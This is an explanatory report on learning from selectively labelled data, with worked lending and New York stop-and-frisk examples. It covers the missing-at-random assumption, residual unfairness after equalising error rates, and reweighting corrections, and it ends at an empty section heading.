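# When Training Labels Are Missing at Random, and When Self-Selection Breaks the Assumption

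## What it means for labels to be missing at random

Labels are missing at random when the chance of observing a case's outcome depends only on facts already on record, not on the outcome itself. The usual example is a bank that wants a model to predict who will repay a loan. The bank can train the model only on people it lent to, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But it plans to use the model on all applicants, including the kind it used to refuse.

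Whether patterns learned from past borrowers hold for all applicants depends on how people came to be in the data. If the bank chose its borrowers using only facts that the model also has, the patterns hold exactly. If selection also depended on something else that is related to repayment, they may not. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes the same problem outside lending. Child-welfare agencies train risk tools only on the reports that caseworkers chose to take up, and courts can learn whether a defendant flees only if the judge did not detain that defendant.

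### Five symbols and a score

Kallus and Zhou describe all such cases with the same notation. X stands for the covariates, the recorded facts that a model may use, such as an applicant's income and past delinquencies. A is the protected attribute, a recorded group membership such as race, sex or age band. Y is the label, the outcome the model has to predict, and Y = 1 is always the favourable outcome, such as repaying. Z = 1 marks the labelled cases, whose outcomes were observed and which therefore enter the training data. T = 1 marks the target population, the people to whom the lender will apply the finished model. A bank that plans to score every applicant can ignore T, because it equals 1 for the whole applicant pool, but a bank that trains on last year's borrowers in one region and then opens in another has to keep track of it.

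A cell is the group of people who share the same X and the same A. A model that uses only X and A assigns everyone in a cell the same score. The best score it could assign is the Bayes score, P(Y=1 | X, A), which is the true probability of the favourable outcome given the recorded facts. If 800 of every 1,000 people in a cell would repay, the Bayes score there is 0.8. No real model matches the Bayes score exactly, but a flexible one trained on plenty of data should come close.

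The bank can use its data to estimate only P(Y=1 | X, A, Z=1), the repayment probability among labelled people in the cell. But it needs P(Y=1 | X, A, T=1), the probability among the people it is about to judge in that cell.

### Three ways for a label to go missing

The vocabulary for missing data goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps in a dataset. Until then, analysts usually assumed that gaps arose entirely by chance, according to Mohan and Pearl (2018) in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*. Rubin showed that a much weaker condition was enough, and statisticians now sort missing data into three kinds.

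Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if Z is independent of X, A and Y. *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* (Feelders, 2003) gives the example of a lender that tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each applicant, or accepts everybody.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if, given X and A, whether a case has a label is independent of its outcome. Feelders's example is a lender that computes a score from the application form and refuses everyone below a cut-off. The refusals are far from random, and most of the people refused would have defaulted. But two applicants with identical forms get the same decision whether or not they would have repaid, so the labels are still MAR.

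Otherwise the labels are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that whether a case has a label still depends on its outcome after accounting for X and A. Feelders keeps the same cut-off and adds a loan officer who occasionally overrides it because of something not on the form.

In these lending examples an official does the selecting, but Mohan and Pearl give a case in which the people being studied do it themselves. A school study records age, gender and obesity, and some pupils do not report their weight. If they lost the questionnaire by accident, the data are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age refuse out of rebelliousness, the data are MAR, since the school knows everyone's age and can compare pupils of the same age. If obese pupils do not answer because they are embarrassed, the data are MNAR, and grouping pupils by age and gender will not correct for the missing answers.

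"Missing at random" (MAR) is a poor name, as several authors cited by Mohan and Pearl have complained, because the missingness is random only among people with the same observed data. Researchers have other names for nearly the same idea. Economists use "selection on observables". Statisticians use "ignorability", though for likelihood-based and Bayesian inference Rubin also required the parameter of the missing-data process to be "distinct" from the one under study. Machine-learning researchers use "covariate shift", meaning that the distribution of covariates differs between labelled and unlabelled cases while the relation of outcome to covariates stays the same. *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (Maity, 2025) treats covariate shift as identical to MAR.

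Even statisticians have used these terms inconsistently. Later writers, including Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues (2023) in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, credit all three categories to Rubin's paper. But Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that Rubin did not mention MCAR there and wrote instead of data "observed at random". They also found that his definition of MAR covered only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later authors mean a condition on every pattern that could have occurred. These two readings led Heitjan to call one dataset MAR and Diggle to say it was not. The dataset had no gaps, but large or small values might have gone missing. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call the stronger reading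 "missing always at random" and add that neither reading is, in general, a statement about conditional independence. But when cases are independent of one another and only the label can be missing, as in the lender's problem, the stronger reading is equivalent to the independence condition given above. This report uses MAR in that sense from here on.

### Why the score survives

Kallus and Zhou state the condition as their Assumption 1, and it has two halves:

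Z ⟂ Y | X, A  and  T ⟂ Y | X, A

The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Once we know X and A, learning whether a person is in the training data gives no further information about their outcome, and neither does learning whether they are in the target population.

The proof that the Bayes score is then the same everywhere takes three lines. Fix a cell, with X = x and A = a. Bayes' rule gives

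P(Y=1 | x, a, Z=1) = P(Z=1 | Y=1, x, a) × P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(Z=1 | x, a).

By the first half of the assumption, people in the cell who would repay get labels at the same rate as the cell as a whole:

P(Z=1 | Y=1, x, a) = P(Z=1 | x, a).

Substitute this into the first line. The two labelling probabilities cancel, which leaves

P(Y=1 | x, a, Z=1) = P(Y=1 | x, a).

The same argument with T in place of Z, using the second half of the assumption, gives P(Y=1 | x, a, T=1) = P(Y=1 | x, a). The labelled and target probabilities are therefore equal, since both equal the population probability.

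Kallus and Zhou conclude that, for any loss that depends on the outcome, the decision rule in X and A with the lowest average loss among labelled people also has the lowest average loss in the target population, provided that nothing restricts the form of the rule. The result can fail when the form is restricted. If the true relation is curved, for example, a model that can only draw straight lines will fit best where most of its data lie, and approved borrowers lie in a different region from applicants at large. Boeken and colleagues also warn that ordinary training of a misspecified model can give the wrong answer even when the labels are MAR.

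### The selection ratio

To see what happens when the assumption fails, write Bayes' rule for Y = 1 as above, write it again for Y = 0, and divide one by the other. The term P(Z=1 | x, a) appears in both and drops out:

P(Y=1 | x, a, Z=1) / P(Y=0 | x, a, Z=1) = [P(Y=1 | x, a) / P(Y=0 | x, a)] × [P(Z=1 | Y=1, x, a) / P(Z=1 | Y=0, x, a)]

Within a cell, the odds of a good outcome among the labelled cases equal the odds in the population times the selection ratio. This ratio is the chance that a good case gets a label, divided by the chance that a bad one does. Under MAR it equals 1.

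Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this identity in *How to be fair?*, a study of how biased data distort models. They assume that selection depends only on the protected attribute and the outcome, so their multiplier is constant within each group. The derivation above does not need this assumption, so the ratio may differ from cell to cell.

A cell contains 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. In the first scenario, the bank lends to half of each group. In the second, it lends to 40% of those who would repay and 80% of those who would default, perhaps because the safer applicants more often withdraw before signing.

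| | Would repay | Would default | Share repaying | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 800 | 200 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| Labelled, selection ratio 1 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| Labelled, selection ratio ½ | 320 | 160 | 67% | 2 to 1 |

In the first scenario, the bank loses half its potential data but still estimates the repayment rate correctly. In the second, it estimates that 67% of such applicants repay, when 80% do. More data would not help, because a cell a hundred times larger would still show 67%. The identity doesn't depend on how many people get labels either. If the bank had lent to 4% of the good applicants and 8% of the bad ones, the ratio would still be one half and the error would be the same size.

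The same ratio distorts the probability by different amounts at different scores. A ratio of one half turns a true repayment probability of 50% into an apparent 33%. It turns 98% into 96%, a smaller change that still nearly doubles the apparent default rate.

Some authors measure the violation differently, which matters when comparing figures. Maity uses the gap in log odds between the unlabelled and the labelled. In the second scenario, 480 of the 520 people without labels would repay and 40 would not, so their odds of repaying are 12 to 1. The odds among the labelled are 2 to 1. The same selection therefore gives a factor of six when the unlabelled are compared with the labelled, but only two when the whole cell is compared with the labelled.

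The bank sees outcomes only for its 480 borrowers, 320 of whom repaid. Feelders shows that, without further assumptions, the bank can only place the cell's true repayment rate within an interval. The rate is 32% if all 520 people without labels would have defaulted, and 84% if all of them would have repaid. The width of the interval always equals the share of people in the cell without labels.

The identity also shows how much of Assumption 1 a lender needs. When the target is the whole population, and some good and some bad cases in the cell have labels, the labelled probability equals the population's if and only if the selection ratio is 1. For a yes-or-no label, that condition is MAR. Boeken and colleagues report a theorem by Bareinboim and co-authors that agrees with this. For discrete variables, and under suitable conditions on the chance of selection, the theorem shows that one can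 recover the probability of Y given X from selected data alone if and only if selection is independent of Y given X.

When the target is narrower than the population, the lender only needs the labelled group and the target group to have the same odds of repayment, and MAR is sufficient but not necessary for that. T has a selection ratio too, and the labelled odds equal the target odds whenever the ratios for Z and T are equal, whatever their value. Suppose the 1,000 people in the cell are the general public, and 60% of those who would repay apply for loans while only 30% of the others do. The applicants number 480 good and 60 bad, odds of 8 to 1 compared with 4 to 1 in the public. The bank lends to half of them at random, which gives 240 good borrowers and 30 bad ones, again 8 to 1. Both halves of Assumption 1 fail, since applying and borrowing each depend on the outcome, yet the score that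 the bank learns is right for next year's applicants as long as the same sort of people keep applying. A rise in unemployment or an advertising campaign could change who applies, and the bank could not foresee that from last year's data.

### When the assumption is plausible

Kallus and Zhou think MAR is appropriate in the settings they list, including lending, policing and bail, because whoever decides which cases enter the data cannot see the outcome in advance. A loan officer, for example, does not know who will default and can base the decision only on observable characteristics, including the protected attribute. Any connection between the decision and the outcome must therefore come from those characteristics.

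The argument is sound but needs one more premise: the characteristics the officer observed must also be in X, where the person training the model can see them. Boeken and colleagues describe a lender that combines an algorithm's prediction with advice from a human expert, who knows things about the applicant that the digital record lacks. The expert cannot see the future any more than the officer can. But if the advice is good, then among applicants with the same record, those who get loans will repay more often than those who don't. The selection ratio is then above 1, and the labelled data overstate how often such applicants repay. The same decisions would be MAR if the record included the expert's advice, so whether a lending process is missing at random depends on what the record contains.

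Kallus and Zhou themselves note an exception. Applicants may choose an outside option, such as another lender's offer, and the bank then never observes whether they default. The availability of such options is related to creditworthiness.

Neither the general argument nor the exception is easy to check from the data. Boeken and colleagues point out that we typically can't test whether label and selection are independent, because the test would require the missing outcomes.

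### Overlap

Even where MAR holds, learning from the labelled cases also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of getting a label: P(Z=1 | x, a) > 0 for each cell the model will have to score. Where that probability is zero, the first line of the proof divides by zero, and the cell has no labelled cases from which to compute a repayment rate.

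Labels can be missing at random even when a whole group has none. The standard example is Feelders's lender, which lends only to applicants above a cut-off and so has no labels for those below it. A model can still make predictions for the rejected applicants by extending the curve it fitted above the cut-off, but those predictions depend on the shape of the curve, with no evidence from similar applicants. Feelders remarks that it would be better to lend to 5% of the applicants below the cut-off, but that this may be expensive.

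Overlap and MAR are separate conditions. A lender that approves some people in every cell on a hunch has overlap but may well not have MAR. Mohan and Pearl point out that overlap is needed because the hidden cases can be arbitrary in any combination of variables with no observed cases.

Estimates become unreliable even before the probability of approval reaches zero. If a cell of 1,000 applicants has a 1% chance of approval, the bank gets about ten labelled cases from it. If the true repayment rate is 80%, an estimate from ten people has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points. Under MAR the estimate is right on average, but the bank has only one sample, and its estimate could be off by that much or more.

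### Cells and overall rates

The equality in the proof holds within each cell but need not hold for the overall repayment rate, although people who hear "missing at random" often expect it to.

Suppose an applicant pool consists of two cells of 1,000 people each. In the first cell 90% would repay a loan, and in the second 50% would. The bank approves 80% of the first cell and 20% of the second, choosing at random within each, so the labels are MAR. Of its 800 borrowers from the first cell, 720 repay, and of its 200 from the second, 100 repay. The repayment rate among borrowers is 82%, which is 12 points higher than the 70% for the whole pool. The rates within each cell are still correct, so the bank can recover the 70% by averaging them over all applicants.

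Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the example of estimating how common an infection is in a population. Researchers can ignore selection that depends only on covariates when they make inferences at given values of those covariates, but not when they estimate how common the infection is overall.

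The distinction determines which statistical methods a lender can safely use on its approved loans. In a worked example by Feelders, half of all applicants are good and half bad. Scores average 6 among the good and 2 among the bad, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the lender accepts anyone above 3. About 86% of accepted applicants are good, and the bad ones average 3.53 because only those scoring above 3 were accepted. Logistic regression models the probability of repayment at each score directly, so it can use the accepted loans as they are. Linear discriminant analysis infers that probability from the overall share of good cases and the distribution of scores within each class. Selection distorts both, so the method gives a biased answer even though the labels are MAR.

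Error rates, like the overall repayment rate, depend on the mix of cells. The share of creditworthy people whom a model would refuse is an average over cells, so it changes when the mix changes, even if the score in every cell is perfect.

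## Why error rates change even when the score does not: a simulated lender and police stops

A lender whose labels are missing at random (MAR) can learn the correct score for every cell and still be badly wrong about its error rates. Suppose it has two cells of 100 applicants each. The Bayes score is 0.9 in the safe cell and 0.5 in the risky cell, so 90 people in the first and 50 in the second would repay. In the past the lender approved 90% of the safe cell and 10% of the risky cell, choosing at random within each, so MAR holds.

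The lender now approves everyone who scores above 0.7, which means the whole safe cell and nobody from the risky cell. It wants to know its true positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants it approves.

| | Would repay, safe cell | Would repay, risky cell | Creditworthy people the rule approves | Future defaulters the rule approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 81 | 5 | 81 of 86 (94%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
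| All applicants | 90 | 50 | 90 of 140 (64%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

Judged on past borrowers, the rule appears to reject one creditworthy applicant in seventeen, but in the applicant pool it rejects more than one in three. The risky cell holds over a third of all creditworthy applicants but very few of the creditworthy borrowers, because the old policy seldom approved anyone in it. The repayment rate among those the rule approves is 90% in both rows only because the rule approves a single cell.

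### Equal opportunity

These errors matter for fairness because several common tests of fairness compare error rates between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed one of the best known, equal opportunity, in 2016. Write Ŷ = 1 when the rule accepts a person. The rule satisfies equal opportunity if

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a)

is the same for every group a. In lending, this means that creditworthy people have the same chance of approval whatever their group. A stricter test, equalised odds, also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in every group.

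Hardt and his co-authors also showed how to make an existing score pass the test without changing the score itself. The lender picks a true positive rate, say 80%, and sets each group's cut-off at the score that 80% of the group's creditworthy members exceed. To do this, the lender must know how scores are distributed among creditworthy people in each group, but it can identify creditworthy people only among its borrowers.

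Suppose that older and younger applicants each have a safe cell and a risky cell like those above. The lender used to approve older applicants by tossing a coin, while it approved 90% of younger applicants in the safe cell and 10% in the risky cell. A cut-off of 0.7 for everybody would approve 64% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. On the borrowers' records, however, it seems to approve 94% of creditworthy younger people and only 64% of older ones. An analyst who wants both groups at 94% would lower the cut-off for older applicants, approving everyone in their safe cell and, by lottery, 84% of their risky cell. The two groups now match on the borrowers' records, but in the applicant pool the lender approves 94% of creditworthy older people and 64% of creditworthy younger people. The adjustment has created a 30-point gap that harms the group that faced the stricter screening.

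Kallus and Zhou call this kind of gap "residual unfairness", which remains in the target population after error rates are equalised on the labelled data.

### A simulated lender

Kallus and Zhou also show the effect in a less contrived setting, a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from an underprivileged one. Each applicant has a recorded number of bank accounts and of delinquent payments, both on a standardised scale with a standard deviation of 1. The advantaged group averages 1 on accounts and 0 on delinquencies, and the underprivileged group averages 0 on accounts and 1 on delinquencies. The chance of repaying is σ(accounts − delinquencies) in the advantaged group and σ(1.25 × accounts − delinquencies) in the underprivileged group, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a number to a probability.

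The same formulas give the chance of approval, so an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying has an 80% chance of getting a loan. Roughly two-thirds of the advantaged group and one-third of the underprivileged group would repay, and the same shares get loans. Kallus and Zhou then hid the outcomes of everyone without a loan and gave all applicants a Bayes score that uses the two recorded facts but not the group. They set the group cut-offs for equal opportunity twice, once using only the approved loans and once using the full population, whose outcomes a real lender could never see.

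For any cut-off chosen for the advantaged group, the matching cut-off for the underprivileged group was higher when calculated from the approved loans than from the full data. Borrowers in both groups score higher than applicants do, but the difference is larger in the underprivileged group, where the lender turned more people away. An analyst who uses only the approved loans to estimate the score that 80% of creditworthy people exceed therefore gets too high a score for both groups, with a larger error for the underprivileged group.

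In the simulation, applicants with the same chance of repaying have the same chance of approval, whatever their group. Unfairness appears even without a prejudiced loan officer, because the screening rejects a larger share of creditworthy applicants from the group with lower scores. Kallus and Zhou write about historical prejudice throughout, but their result requires only that past selection shifted the scores of one group's good members more than the other's.

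### Which group loses

The size and direction of residual unfairness follow from a short calculation. For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate in the target population minus the true positive rate among the labelled, both at that group's cut-off. Let ε be the target population's true positive rate in group a minus that in group b, so a positive ε means that the rule is unfair to group b. Proposition 1 of Kallus and Zhou states that, for any rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the labelled data,

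ε = Δ_a − Δ_b.

The proof takes one step, because the two labelled rates are equal and cancel in the subtraction. In the age example, Δ is 0 for older applicants and −30 points for younger ones, so ε is 30 points against the younger applicants.

Proposition 2 covers the starkest case, in which creditworthy people in group a have lower scores among the labelled than in the target population, while those in group b have higher ones. "Lower" means that at every cut-off, at least as large a share falls below it (first-order stochastic dominance). Under these conditions, no rule equalised on the labelled data can be unfair to group a, and at least one must be unfair to group b. In lending terms, the old policy approved creditworthy group-a applicants even when their scores were low, but only the highest-scoring ones from group b. Kallus and Zhou call this "disparate benefit of the doubt".

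A lender that cares about repayment will seldom fit that description, as they acknowledge, because it will favour high scores in both groups, which makes Δ negative for both. Proposition 4 covers this more common case. If there is a range of cut-offs in which Δ_a at any cut-off exceeds Δ_b at any cut-off, then every equalised rule whose cut-offs lie in that range is unfair to group b. In the simulation, the range covers all rules with a true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 on the approved loans. The proposition does not show whether rules outside that range are unfair, but few lenders would want a rule that refuses half of their good customers.

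Which group will be harmed is not always obvious in advance. In a supplement, Kallus and Zhou use a real dataset of credit-card holders to compare people below the median age of about 32 with older ones. They treat all the cardholders as the target population, so every outcome is known. When they hid the tenth with the lowest incomes, equalising the error rates on the rest harmed the young over a range of cut-offs. When they instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, it harmed the old. Income had a correlation of −0.32 with being young, but income per dependent had almost none (0.03), since older people earn more but also support larger households.

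Proposition 7 states that if selection depends on the group alone, so that P(Z=1 | X, A) = P(Z=1 | A), and the same holds for T, then under MAR the gap in error rates between groups is the same in the labelled data as in the target population. A lender that approved a random 80% of men and a random 20% of women would be discriminating against women, but its female borrowers would have the same mix of cells as its female applicants. Its error rates for women would therefore be right on average, though noisier because the data would include fewer women. Kallus and Zhou expect this kind of selection to be rare, because selection usually works through factors correlated with group membership, such as where a person lives.

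### Reweighting

Since the labelled data contain the right cells in the wrong proportions, a lender can repair its error rates by restoring the proportions. Proposition 6 of Kallus and Zhou does this by giving every labelled case the weight

p(x, a) = P(T=1 | x, a) / P(Z=1 | x, a),

which is proportional to the number of people in the target population for whom the case stands. The idea is much older than fair machine learning. Survey statisticians have used it since Horvitz and Thompson published their estimator in 1952.

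In the two-cell example, the target population is the whole pool, so the weight is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a borrower from the safe cell and 1/0.1 = 10 for a borrower from the risky cell. To estimate the true positive rate, the lender counts each of the 81 safe borrowers who repaid as 1.11 people, for a total of 90, and each of the 5 risky borrowers who repaid as 10 people, for a total of 50. The rule approves the safe cell, so the estimate is 90/(90 + 50) = 64%, which is correct.

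That calculation relies on MAR. The lender computes the weight for the risky cell from the approval rate of the whole cell, good and bad applicants together, and applies it to the good ones. This is valid only if good applicants got loans at the same rate as everyone else in their cell. If good applicants in the risky cell had only a 5% chance of approval, the same weight of 10 would recover only half of them.

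Kallus and Zhou show that the weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor within each group. The true positive rate divides one weighted count by another from the same group, so the factor cancels. Their Proposition 8 uses the weights to check the direction of the error. The true positive rate is higher in the target population than among the labelled if and only if the average weight is greater among the good people the rule accepts than among the good people it refuses. Here the average weight is 1.11 for the good people accepted and 10 for those refused, so the true positive rate must be lower in the target population.

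Estimating the weights requires data that many organisations lack. A bank that has kept every application, including the refused ones, can estimate each applicant's chance of approval, for example with a logistic regression of Z on X and A, and take the reciprocal. A police department with records only of the people it stopped cannot do this. It needs a separate sample from the target population, with the same covariates but not the labels, to compare how common each kind of person is in the sample and in its records. Kallus and Zhou say that such information is available only "in rare situations".

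Even for the bank with full records, the estimate of 64% is noisy, because it depends heavily on ten borrowers from the risky cell, five of whom happened to repay. If six had repaid, the estimate would have been 60%, and if four had, 69%. Weighting cannot work for a cell in which no one got a loan, because it has no borrowers to weight.

### When the model is too simple

Even under MAR, selection can distort the score as well as the error rates if the model is too simple to give each cell its own value.

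Suppose a lender divides its applicants into three income bands of 100 people each. Half of the low band would repay, and 90% of the middle and high bands would. The lender approves a random 10% of the low band and a random 90% of the others, so MAR holds and every band has some labels. It then fits a straight line through the repayment rates by least squares.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
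|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Straight line fitted to all applicants | 57% | 77% | 97% |
| Straight line fitted to borrowers | 76% | 84% | 93% |

The line fitted to borrowers is more accurate for the two bands with many borrowers than for the low band. With a 70% cut-off, a lender using this line would approve applicants in the low band, half of whom default, while a lender using the line fitted to all applicants would refuse them. Reweighting the borrowers by 10 and 1.11 recovers the line fitted to all applicants. That line is still wrong in every band, but it is the best straight-line fit for the whole pool.

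Shimodaira showed in 2000 that if a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the truth, ordinary training finds it whatever the mix of training cases. If the model cannot, ordinary training finds the best approximation for the training population, and weighting is needed to find the best one for the target population. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues extended this to kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves, in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). As data accumulate, their predictor converges to the closest function that the method can represent, and the weights determine how closeness is measured. They also found that clipping, which caps the largest weights, can make the estimate converge faster than the exact weights do if the cap is well chosen.

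*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems in which the model can represent the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data alone achieves the best error rate possible for any algorithm, and needs less data than the weighted version. Very flexible models come closer to meeting that condition, which may be why some experiments with large neural networks found that weighting made little difference. This applies only to training, so a lender with a perfect score still needs the weights, or something equivalent, to measure its true positive rate among applicants.

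A lender's model can also get worse when it is retrained only on the customers whom the last model accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. The lender records one fact x about each person, which is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and everybody would repay. The model's score is σ(θx), where θ can range from 0 to some maximum. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0, which gives each person a score of 50%. But any model with θ above 0 approves only the people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on them drives θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the people with x = −1 now score 5%, though all of them would have repaid. Selection here depends on x alone, so MAR holds. The example combines a model that is too simple with a failure of overlap, since nobody with x = −1 gets a loan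 whose outcome could correct the mistake.

### Police stops in New York

Kallus and Zhou looked for residual unfairness in real data from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City programme under which police officers could stop pedestrians on reasonable suspicion, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in about 90% of the stops. They had to fill in a form after each stop, so the records are detailed, but they cover only the people officers stopped.

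The researchers imagined a police department that uses the records to decide whom to stop. They took the stops on suspicion of criminal possession of a weapon and trained a logistic regression to predict innocence, meaning that a search would find no weapon. The covariates were precinct, sex, the location of the stop and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. They then adjusted the rule to equalise error rates across five racial groups while minimising total error, with the two kinds of error weighted 25 to 1. The resulting error rates make sense only if missing one weapon counts as much as targeting 25 innocent people. If the weights were reversed, the rule would target only people whose predicted chance of being armed was above 96%, which is almost nobody.

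Kallus and Zhou took the whole city as the target population. Census survey data from 2010 gave them the number of residents of each race in each precinct. They weighted each stop by the share of city residents with that race and precinct, divided by the share of recorded stops with the same race and precinct. They clipped the weights at 10, which limits the noise but gives too little weight to the kinds of residents police rarely stop. The census doesn't record the other covariates, such as the reasons for suspicion, so Kallus and Zhou assumed that, among people of the same race in the same precinct, those covariates have the same distribution in the city as among the people stopped.

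The table shows the rule adjusted for equal opportunity. Innocence is the favourable label, so equal opportunity means that innocent people in each group are equally likely to be left alone.

| | Innocent people targeted, in recorded stops | Innocent people targeted, in the city | Armed people missed, in recorded stops | Armed people missed, in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 19% | 20% |
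| Black | 11% | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 13% | 12% |

In the recorded stops, the rule wrongly targets 11% of innocent people in every group. In the reweighted city, the figure stays at 11% for white people but rises for the other four groups, reaching 20% for white Hispanic people. The share of armed people whom the rule misses falls in those same four groups. The same pattern would appear if someone lowered the level of suspicion needed to target those groups but not white people. Equalised odds, which forces the rule to depend less on the covariates, narrows the differences but does not remove them. Under it, the rule targets 14% of innocent people in every group in the recorded stops, but between 15% (white) and 22% (white Hispanic) in the city.

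### People who leave no record

The city columns rest on two assumptions, and the one about the remaining covariates is harder to believe. Reasons for suspicion exist because an officer found somebody suspicious. If they were as common among all the Black residents of a precinct as among the Black people police stopped there, the average resident would look as suspicious as the average person stopped. The 20% is therefore the share of innocent white Hispanic people whom such a rule would target in a hypothetical population with the city's mix of race and precinct and the behaviour of the people stopped, not in New York itself. Within that population, the differences in geography and race are still enough to undo the adjustment.

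The other assumption, MAR, is hard to state here. It requires that, among people with the same covariates, armed and unarmed people are equally likely to be stopped. But people who were not stopped have no form, and so no recorded reasons for suspicion to use as covariates. We would have to ask what an officer would have written about them.

If that question has an answer, skilled officers will probably break the MAR assumption. Like the lender's human expert, an officer notices things that the record barely conveys, such as someone holding a jacket closed. The selection ratio, with innocence as the good outcome, would then be below 1, and the stops would make people look more dangerous than they are. Suppose that in some cell 1% of people carry a weapon and officers are ten times as likely to stop an armed person as an unarmed one. About 9% of the people stopped would then be armed. Propositions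 1, 2 and 4 would still apply, since they concern the distribution of the department's score, but the reweighted figures would be unreliable because Proposition 6 requires MAR.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) starts from the opposite assumption about the same programme and reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. In its model, officers see things that are not in the data and search anyone whose estimated chance of carrying contraband exceeds some threshold. A prejudiced officer sets a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. The searches of Black pedestrians then include more people who gave little cause for suspicion, so a smaller share of these searches find contraband at every value of the recorded covariates. A model trained on the searches therefore gives Black people lower risk scores the more prejudiced the officers were, an effect the paper calls "bias reversal". In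 the extreme case, officers search every Black pedestrian, so there is no selection and the score is correct. In lending or hiring, a prejudiced manager sets a higher threshold, the few members of the group who meet it are unusually good, and the model overrates the rest of the group.

Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of searches from 2008 to 2013, treating the officer's stated reason for the stop as unavailable to the model, whereas Kallus and Zhou had included it as a covariate. They imitated officers with different degrees of prejudice by keeping half of the searches each time and raising the Black share of that half from 80% to 95%. As the prejudice grew, fewer Black people fell in the top half of predicted risk. This result depends on training the model on what searches found. When they trained it to predict the search itself, or counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing,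 more Black people fell in the top half.

The two results are compatible. Rambachan and Roth show how the score changes when MAR fails. They compare more prejudiced officers with less prejudiced ones, and do not judge whether the score is fair at any given level of prejudice. Kallus and Zhou show how error rates change when the score does not. If a department stops Black pedestrians on weak evidence, its scores could exaggerate Black pedestrians' risk less than white pedestrians' risk while its equal-opportunity adjustment also fails.

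Officers also fail to report some of the stops they make. A federal court appointed the NYPD Monitor to check whether the department's stops comply with the law, and the Monitor's team audits body-camera video to find unreported stops. In the 2025 audits, 26% of the stops in the sample had no report. But the team had drawn a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, regardless of how common the category was, so the figure described only the sample. In a corrected report of October 2026, the team reweighted the results to the citywide mix, the same repair as in Proposition 6, and the share fell to 18%, or over 5,500 unreported stops in the year. Reporting has improved since 2022, when the reweighted share was 40%.

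A stop enters the data only if the officer also fills in the form, so unreported stops add a second stage of selection. The loss is harmless if officers skip the form at random. But if they skip it more often after finding nothing, labelling depends directly on the outcome, and no covariate on the form can correct for this. An overall rate of 18% could arise either way.

### Lenders that learn as they go

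*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a June 2026 paper, deals with the gap between the labelled and the target population in another way. It studies what an analyst can learn about the fairness-accuracy frontier, and with what statistical confidence, when the test data contain outcomes for only some people. The frontier consists of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any algorithm could achieve with given covariates.

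The other line of research follows a lender over many rounds of decisions, in which each round's approvals determine both the next round's data and the applicants' future prospects. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a lender that checks equal opportunity only on the people it has just accepted will always find a gap of zero between groups. Every creditworthy person in that sample was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. An algorithm meant to close the gap therefore has no measured gap to correct.

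The algorithm instead predicts the outcomes of refused applicants and includes those predictions in the fairness check, which introduces a new error. The simplest fairness measure is the difference between two groups' overall repayment rates. The error in each group's rate equals the share of its members whom the lender refused times the average prediction error for the refused members. If the lender refuses 60% of a group and overestimates the refused members' repayment rate by 10 points, it overestimates the whole group's rate by 6 points. The algorithm keeps this error small by training the predictor with weights like those above, and by approving some riskier applicants so that accepted applicants do not become too different from refused ones. The weights are based on the chance that any earlier version of the policy would have approved such a person, so they don't grow as large as they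 would under the latest policy alone.

In a simulated credit market, applicants have scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one when they repay a loan, fall by one when they default, and stay the same when the lender refuses them. Four standard algorithms, three of them designed to respect fairness or other constraints, left gaps in the true positive rate of 0.30 to 0.41. The algorithm of Valdrighi and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.03, and an algorithm given everyone's true outcome reduced it to 0.05. The fairer results of the new algorithm cost money. From a starting balance of 1,000, it averaged 1,246 over the simulation, compared with about 1,625 to 1,630 for the standard algorithms.

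A variant that always refused applicants with less than a 25% chance of approval, which breaks the overlap assumption, still kept the gap at 0.05. In a simulation of school admissions that used a different fairness measure, no algorithm got the gap below 0.12, mostly because admissions in that simulation have little effect on who is qualified. All of these simulations satisfy MAR by design, because the lender's decision depends only on the recorded facts and the group, and every applicant accepts any loan offered.

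## Leaving out race and sex: a fintech lender's credit model

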